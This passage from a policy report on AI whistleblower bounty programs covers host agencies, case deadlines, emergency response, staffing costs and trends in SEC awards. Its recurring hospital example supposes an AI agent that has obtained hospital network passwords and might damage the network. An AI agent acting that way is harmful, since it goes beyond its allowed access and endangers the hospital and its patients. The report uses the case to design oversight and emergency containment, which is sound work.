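The chips bill would also give the bureau a financial interest in its own cases. The text that the U.S. Senate passed would let the bureau spend the fund on export enforcement in general once it had paid all outstanding awards. IAPS warns that this could lead the bureau to pursue unjust penalties to raise money, and recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's core work. The sums could be tempting, since annual penalties in export cases have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion since fiscal 2011, while the bureau's entire budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025.

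The SEC has more experience with whistleblowers than any other candidate, but it can act only when a company deceives investors. In fiscal 2026 it opened an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, whose staff use AI to look for securities fraud but do not test frontier models.

A state attorney general is the best host in the United States today for a bounty office that handles reports about model safety. California's attorney general already brings the lawsuits under SB 53, so a bounty law would only have to add a reporting office and some technical staff. The attorney general could borrow specialists from a government laboratory while the office was new. Because an elected attorney general might chase publicity or avoid offending a large local employer, the head of the bounty office should serve a fixed term.

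A dedicated AI agency would be better in the long run if it could attract good people. That would be difficult on ordinary government salaries, so the agency would need its own pay scale. It should also make staff wait at least a year before joining a company they have investigated.

The EU AI Office already has a reporting tool, technical staff and the power to seek large fines. It lacks only awards, which would require new EU legislation. Its main weakness is that the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and may hesitate to fine an American developer during a dispute.

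A private fund would do best to support a public program by paying for lawyers and advice.

Whistleblowers will sometimes report to the wrong agency, whichever one the legislature chooses to host the program. An AI law should therefore list several agencies that can receive a report and forward it, and should count the report as filed on the date the first of them received it.

### Eight steps and their deadlines

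The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2013) divided the process into intake, tracking and award claims. An AI program needs more steps, mainly because some dangers can't wait for an ordinary review.

| Step | What the office does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Records the time and issues a case number | Immediately (suggested) |
| Urgent-danger check | Decides whether serious harm could come before the ordinary review ends | One hour if marked urgent, one day otherwise (suggested) |
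| Credibility decision | Opens a formal investigation or rejects the report | 60 days from receipt (chips bill) |
| Investigation | Gathers evidence and updates the whistleblower | First update within 90 days of the report, then at least every 90 (chips bill) |
| Sanction | Hears the company, then fines it or closes the case | None fixed |
| Claim | Invites whistleblowers to apply for an award | 90 days to apply (SEC) |
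| Award decision | Decides who gets paid and how much | 180 days from the end of the claim period (suggested) |
| Appeal | Sends disputed decisions to a court | 30 days to file (SEC) |

The office should record when each report arrives, because the time can decide who gets paid. If two engineers report the same false filing on the same morning, the second may have told the authority nothing new. The office should also record who opened each report and where it was sent. The SEC denies awards when a claimant's information never reached its enforcement staff or when staff did not use it. That is fair if the information was useless, but not if the office mislaid it. An AI law should treat a report as having helped if it contained the facts that later proved the case but the office failed to pass it on.

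The chips bill doesn't define a "credible" report. An office could reasonably treat a report as credible if the facts would amount to a violation if true and investigators have something they can check. The bill also sets no consequence for missing the 60-day deadline, and a busy office could meet it by rejecting unread reports just before time runs out. An AI law should require the office to send undecided reports to a supervisor and to give whistleblowers a reason for every rejection, so they know what further evidence would help.

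The bill that passed requires an update only every 90 days, although *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report on the vote, gives the interval as 30. A credibility decision on a report made on March 1 would be due by April 30, but the person who made the report might not hear about it until May 30. The next update could come as late as August 28.

The Secretary may also leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, including whether one exists, so a lawful update might contain almost nothing. An AI office should tell the whistleblower about the credibility decision within a week, unless it has a specific reason to think this would endanger the case.

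Under the bill, investigations should end within "a reasonable amount of time", which is too vague to enforce. Even a good office will close many cases without a fine. The SEC closed 1,095 matters in fiscal 2025 after investigating them, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and filed 456 enforcement actions. The office should record why it closes each case, because weak evidence and a lack of staff need different responses.

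Before imposing a sanction, the authority has to let the company respond. Under the SEC's new enforcement manual, companies ordinarily get four weeks to respond to proposed charges, up from about two, and staff are told to make reasonable efforts to show them relevant parts of the file, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. An AI authority should keep whistleblowers' reports in a separate file so that it can share evidence without identifying the whistleblower.

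The authority should also publish its findings when a company settles. In May 2026 the SEC dropped a 54-year-old policy that had barred defendants who settled from publicly denying its allegations. One chief executive then issued a press release that both announced an agreed judgment and denied every allegation. An AI whistleblower whose employer did this might struggle to convince the next employer that she had told the truth.

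An AI office should write to everyone whose report it used, or to their lawyers, and start the claim period from that message, rather than rely on a public notice as the SEC does.

Award decisions can take much longer than necessary. An audit by the SEC's Inspector General described a significant backlog of claims, which the agency later reduced by improving its tracking system, changing its rules and speeding up the drafting of its attorneys' statements on how each claimant helped. The average wait for a final decision fell from nearly four years before late 2019 to more than a year in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). An AI office could have investigators write these statements as soon as they close a case, before they forget who contributed what. Someone outside the investigation should then decide the award.

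The chips bill provides no appeal against an award decision. SEC claimants can appeal most decisions to a federal appeals court, but they can't challenge the award percentage if it falls within the legal range. According to Zuckerman Spaeder's *SEC Inspector General Grades Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program*, the SEC's Inspector General thought the appeals process did not appear too onerous for the agency, though the program was very young at the time.

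### Acting before anyone proves a violation

In the earlier hospital example, a compliance officer learned that an AI agent had obtained passwords to a hospital network and might damage it within days. Under the chips bill's timetable, the authority would have two months to decide whether her report was credible.

The bill has a similar gap for hardware. Its portal must accept reports about goods that are "about to be exported", but the 60-day deadline applies to these reports too, and by then the chips could be running in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can already issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from exporting for up to 180 days to prevent an imminent violation. But the bill doesn't require staff to send urgent reports quickly to the official who can issue the order.

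Under US mine-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of a mine even if the operator has broken no rule. A miner who reasonably believes that such a danger exists can demand an immediate inspection, and the operator's copy of the request leaves out the miner's name.

An AI law could create a similar route:

1. A trained duty officer reads every report marked urgent within an hour and, if it is safe, calls the whistleblower.
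2. The officer asks what could happen, how soon, and what would prevent it, then tries to confirm at least one important fact with somebody else. In the example, the hospital could check whether anyone had used the passwords.
3. The officer calls the developer's emergency contact and asks the company to contain the danger.
4. If the company refuses, the head of the authority can order the least damaging step that would work, such as cutting the agent's network access, for up to 72 hours.
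5. A judge must approve any extension.

The office can justify a short pause with much weaker evidence than it would need for a fine. Suppose disconnecting the agent would cost the developer $2 million and an attack on the hospital would do $200 million of damage. If disconnecting the agent would certainly prevent the attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. But 1 percent would be too low a legal standard, because a rival could invent a story that met it. The law should require reasonable grounds to expect serious harm, and independent confirmation of at least one fact wherever time allows.

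Acting quickly also makes it harder to hide the whistleblower's identity. If the authority calls the company on Monday afternoon, managers will wonder who talked to it that morning. The duty officer should warn her about this before calling. Where possible, the hospital should raise the alarm itself, since it has its own reason to ask about the passwords.

A quick response could also cost the whistleblower her award. If the developer disconnects the agent on Monday and files any required incident report on time, there may be no violation and no fine to share, so she might have earned more by waiting until the agent had damaged the hospital.

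The law can preserve her claim in three ways. It should treat Monday as the date of her report for everything the authority learns because of it, including anything the company admits after the call. It should give her 30 days after an emergency phone call to file any sworn statement an award requires. And if no fine follows, it should let the expert panel described earlier make a fixed award once investigators confirm that the danger was real and that her warning helped stop it.

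A prevented attack may leave little evidence, so the officer should order the developer to preserve the agent's instructions and logs in every urgent case, even when the developer is cooperating.

### How many people the office needs

The SEC received about 15,000 tips in fiscal 2025, not counting those from the two prolific senders described earlier. At two hours each, reading them would take 30,000 hours. An employee has about 1,700 working hours a year after holidays, leave and training, so the first reading alone would occupy about 18 full-time staff. Spending the same time on each of the 27,000 tips received in total would take about 32.

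The SEC reported that its Office of the Whistleblower had three front-line supervisors, 18 attorneys, four other specialists and four contractors in fiscal 2024. Much of their work was assessing award claims, while a separate office first sorted the tips. The University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022) reported that in 2021 the SEC received nearly 50 tips every workday and had a few dozen people to sift them. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 108 tips a workday, including tips from the two prolific senders, and its headcount fell 17 percent.

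According to the Kansas article, the law professor Alexander Platt argues that the SEC and the CFTC have coped by leaving much of the sorting of tips to private lawyers. Platt wrote in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that about a quarter of SEC award money had gone to clients of lawyers who used to work at the agency. Clients of lawyers who had won before also received much larger awards than clients of lawyers winning for the first time.

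*FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program*, published by Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that supports whistleblower awards, examined the same documents and found no evidence of favoritism. Platt's figures don't prove favoritism either, because experienced lawyers can choose the strongest cases and know how to present them. Still, an AI office can easily reduce the risk of favoritism by hiding the lawyer's name from whoever reads the report first. It should also publish success rates for people with and without lawyers.

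An AI program would probably receive far fewer reports than the SEC. The estimate below starts with 1,000 reports a year, as in the earlier screening example. It assumes that about 90 need a closer check and 40 lead to an investigation.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1,000 reports at 2 hours each | 1.2 |
| Credibility checks | 90 reports at 80 hours each | 4.2 |
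| Investigations | 40 cases at 1,000 hours each | 23.5 |
| Urgent-danger desk | One person on duty at all hours | 5.2 |
| Total | | About 34 |

At $200,000 each, these people would cost about $6.8 million a year, more than the $5 million that the developer fee suggested earlier would raise. That total excludes award decisions and trials. Investigations account for most of the cost, so a legislature that paid only for a portal and a few readers would accumulate credible reports that nobody investigated. A program inside an existing regulator could share that regulator's investigators, but should have a guaranteed number of them.

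The SEC's office began with five attorneys and one paralegal, each borrowed for one year from another part of the agency, according to an SEC letter to Senator Grassley. An AI office could also open quickly with borrowed staff, but one-year loans would end before most cases did, so the office should hire permanent investigators during that year.

AI tools may increase the number of reports. Whistleblower attorneys told Jarvis (2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*) that AI was causing a surge of tips, some of which might eventually produce "compelling" cases. The SEC's total fell slightly to about 26,000 in fiscal 2026, but this could hide an increase in tips from everyone else if the two prolific senders sent fewer that year.

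### How SEC awards fell under the same rules

An agency's leaders can weaken a bounty program without amending it. They can bring fewer cases, accept smaller fines, interpret the award rules more strictly or stop advertising the program. SEC awards fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $60 million in fiscal 2025, although the legal range for awards stayed the same.

| Fiscal year | Awards | All enforcement actions | Money ordered, after adjustments |
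|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 784 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | $255 million | 583 | About $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | Just over $60 million | 456 | About $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | Over $158 million | 348 | $860 million |

The adjustments, which apply from 2024, remove unusual items such as money that defendants had already paid through other cases.

The SEC also issued final denials to 275 individuals in fiscal 2025 and made awards to 48. Whistleblower Network News calculated in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that the SEC granted about 16 percent of award claims in 2025, down from 35 percent in 2024.

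Lawyers who represent whistleblowers disagree about the reasons. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) argues that the SEC became stricter about who qualifies and how much they receive, and notes that it stopped issuing a press release for each award. The SEC's decisions in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 seem to support this view. It denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

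Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) puts more weight on staffing and timing. The SEC had fewer employees and more tips. In fiscal 2025 it paid out nearly three times as much as it awarded, mostly for awards made in earlier years. Its accounts listed another $218 million to $654 million in probable future awards. Both law firms earn money when people bring claims, so they have a reason to sound hopeful about the future.

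The change of administration may have slowed decisions too. The SEC called fiscal 2025 a "unique period of transition", and it filed 58 percent of that year's enforcement actions before President Trump took office in January, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). The SEC may also have been clearing out old, weak claims. It issued 198 preliminary summary dispositions, a quick way to handle straightforward denials. Clearing a backlog of weak claims lowers the share granted even if the standard stays the same.

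The fall in enforcement actions probably explains little of the 2025 drop in awards, because awards usually come years after the SEC files a case. Annual totals also depend heavily on awards to a few people. In April 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), the SEC made one award of more than $50 million, about a third of that year's total.

Awards recovered to more than $158 million, shared by 65 people, which suggests that delay was an important part of the 2025 decline. Stricter decisions may also have contributed, but the total doesn't show how many good claims the SEC rejected.

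The larger threat to whistleblowers may come later. If the SEC collected all $860 million ordered in fiscal 2026, and whistleblowers received the full 30 percent in every case, their awards would total $258 million. The awards will be much smaller, because many cases involve no whistleblower and violators often don't pay. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins says that the number of actions and the money ordered "are not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement. He may be right about the quality of the cases, but whistleblowers' awards are still a percentage of the money collected.

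An AI program would be even more vulnerable to such a change, because a new authority might bring only a few cases a year. The authority's head could stop nearly all awards by replacing fines with private warnings. The law should require the authority to explain to the legislature, in confidence if necessary, why it closed each credible report without a sanction. The fixed awards proposed earlier should also cover violations that the authority confirms but remedies without a fine.

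### Signs of failure

In the program's early years, the SEC's Inspector General called for performance measures for sorting tips. An AI law should require its office to publish such measures from the start.

| Sign of failure | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sit unread | Time to first decision | Staff can meet a deadline by rejecting reports |
| Good reports go nowhere | Share of reports investigated | Mass-produced reports lower the share |
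| Whistleblowers wait years for money | Time from report to payment | Unpaid cases drop out of the average |
| Names or secrets escape | Confirmed leaks from the office | Some leaks go unnoticed |
| Employers punish whistleblowers | Proven retaliation per 100 whistleblowers | Many victims never bring a claim |
| The authority brings bad cases | Share of fines later overturned | An office that takes only easy cases looks perfect |

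Averages can hide the worst delays. If an office decides 90 reports in 10 days each and takes 200 days for each of the other 10, the median is 10 days and the mean is 29. The office should also publish the time taken by the slowest tenth and the number of undecided reports by age.

Outside auditors should reread a random sample of rejected reports. If the office rejects 900 reports in a year and the auditors find that 3 out of a sample of 100 deserved an investigation, the office has probably missed about 27 in total. Auditors could also submit a few realistic test reports, including an urgent one at two in the morning, to find out whether anybody responds.

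To measure retaliation, the office should contact every whistleblower it can reach six months and two years after their report, since court rulings will come too late to warn anyone. If more people report dismissal or blacklisting, the office should check whether the same employer or investigative mistake recurs.

When only a few companies build frontier models, the office could expose a whistleblower by publishing figures on the reports it receives. If it disclosed one urgent report in March about a San Francisco developer, managers might be able to guess who sent it. The office should publish yearly totals without naming companies, and give the detailed figures to auditors cleared to see them.
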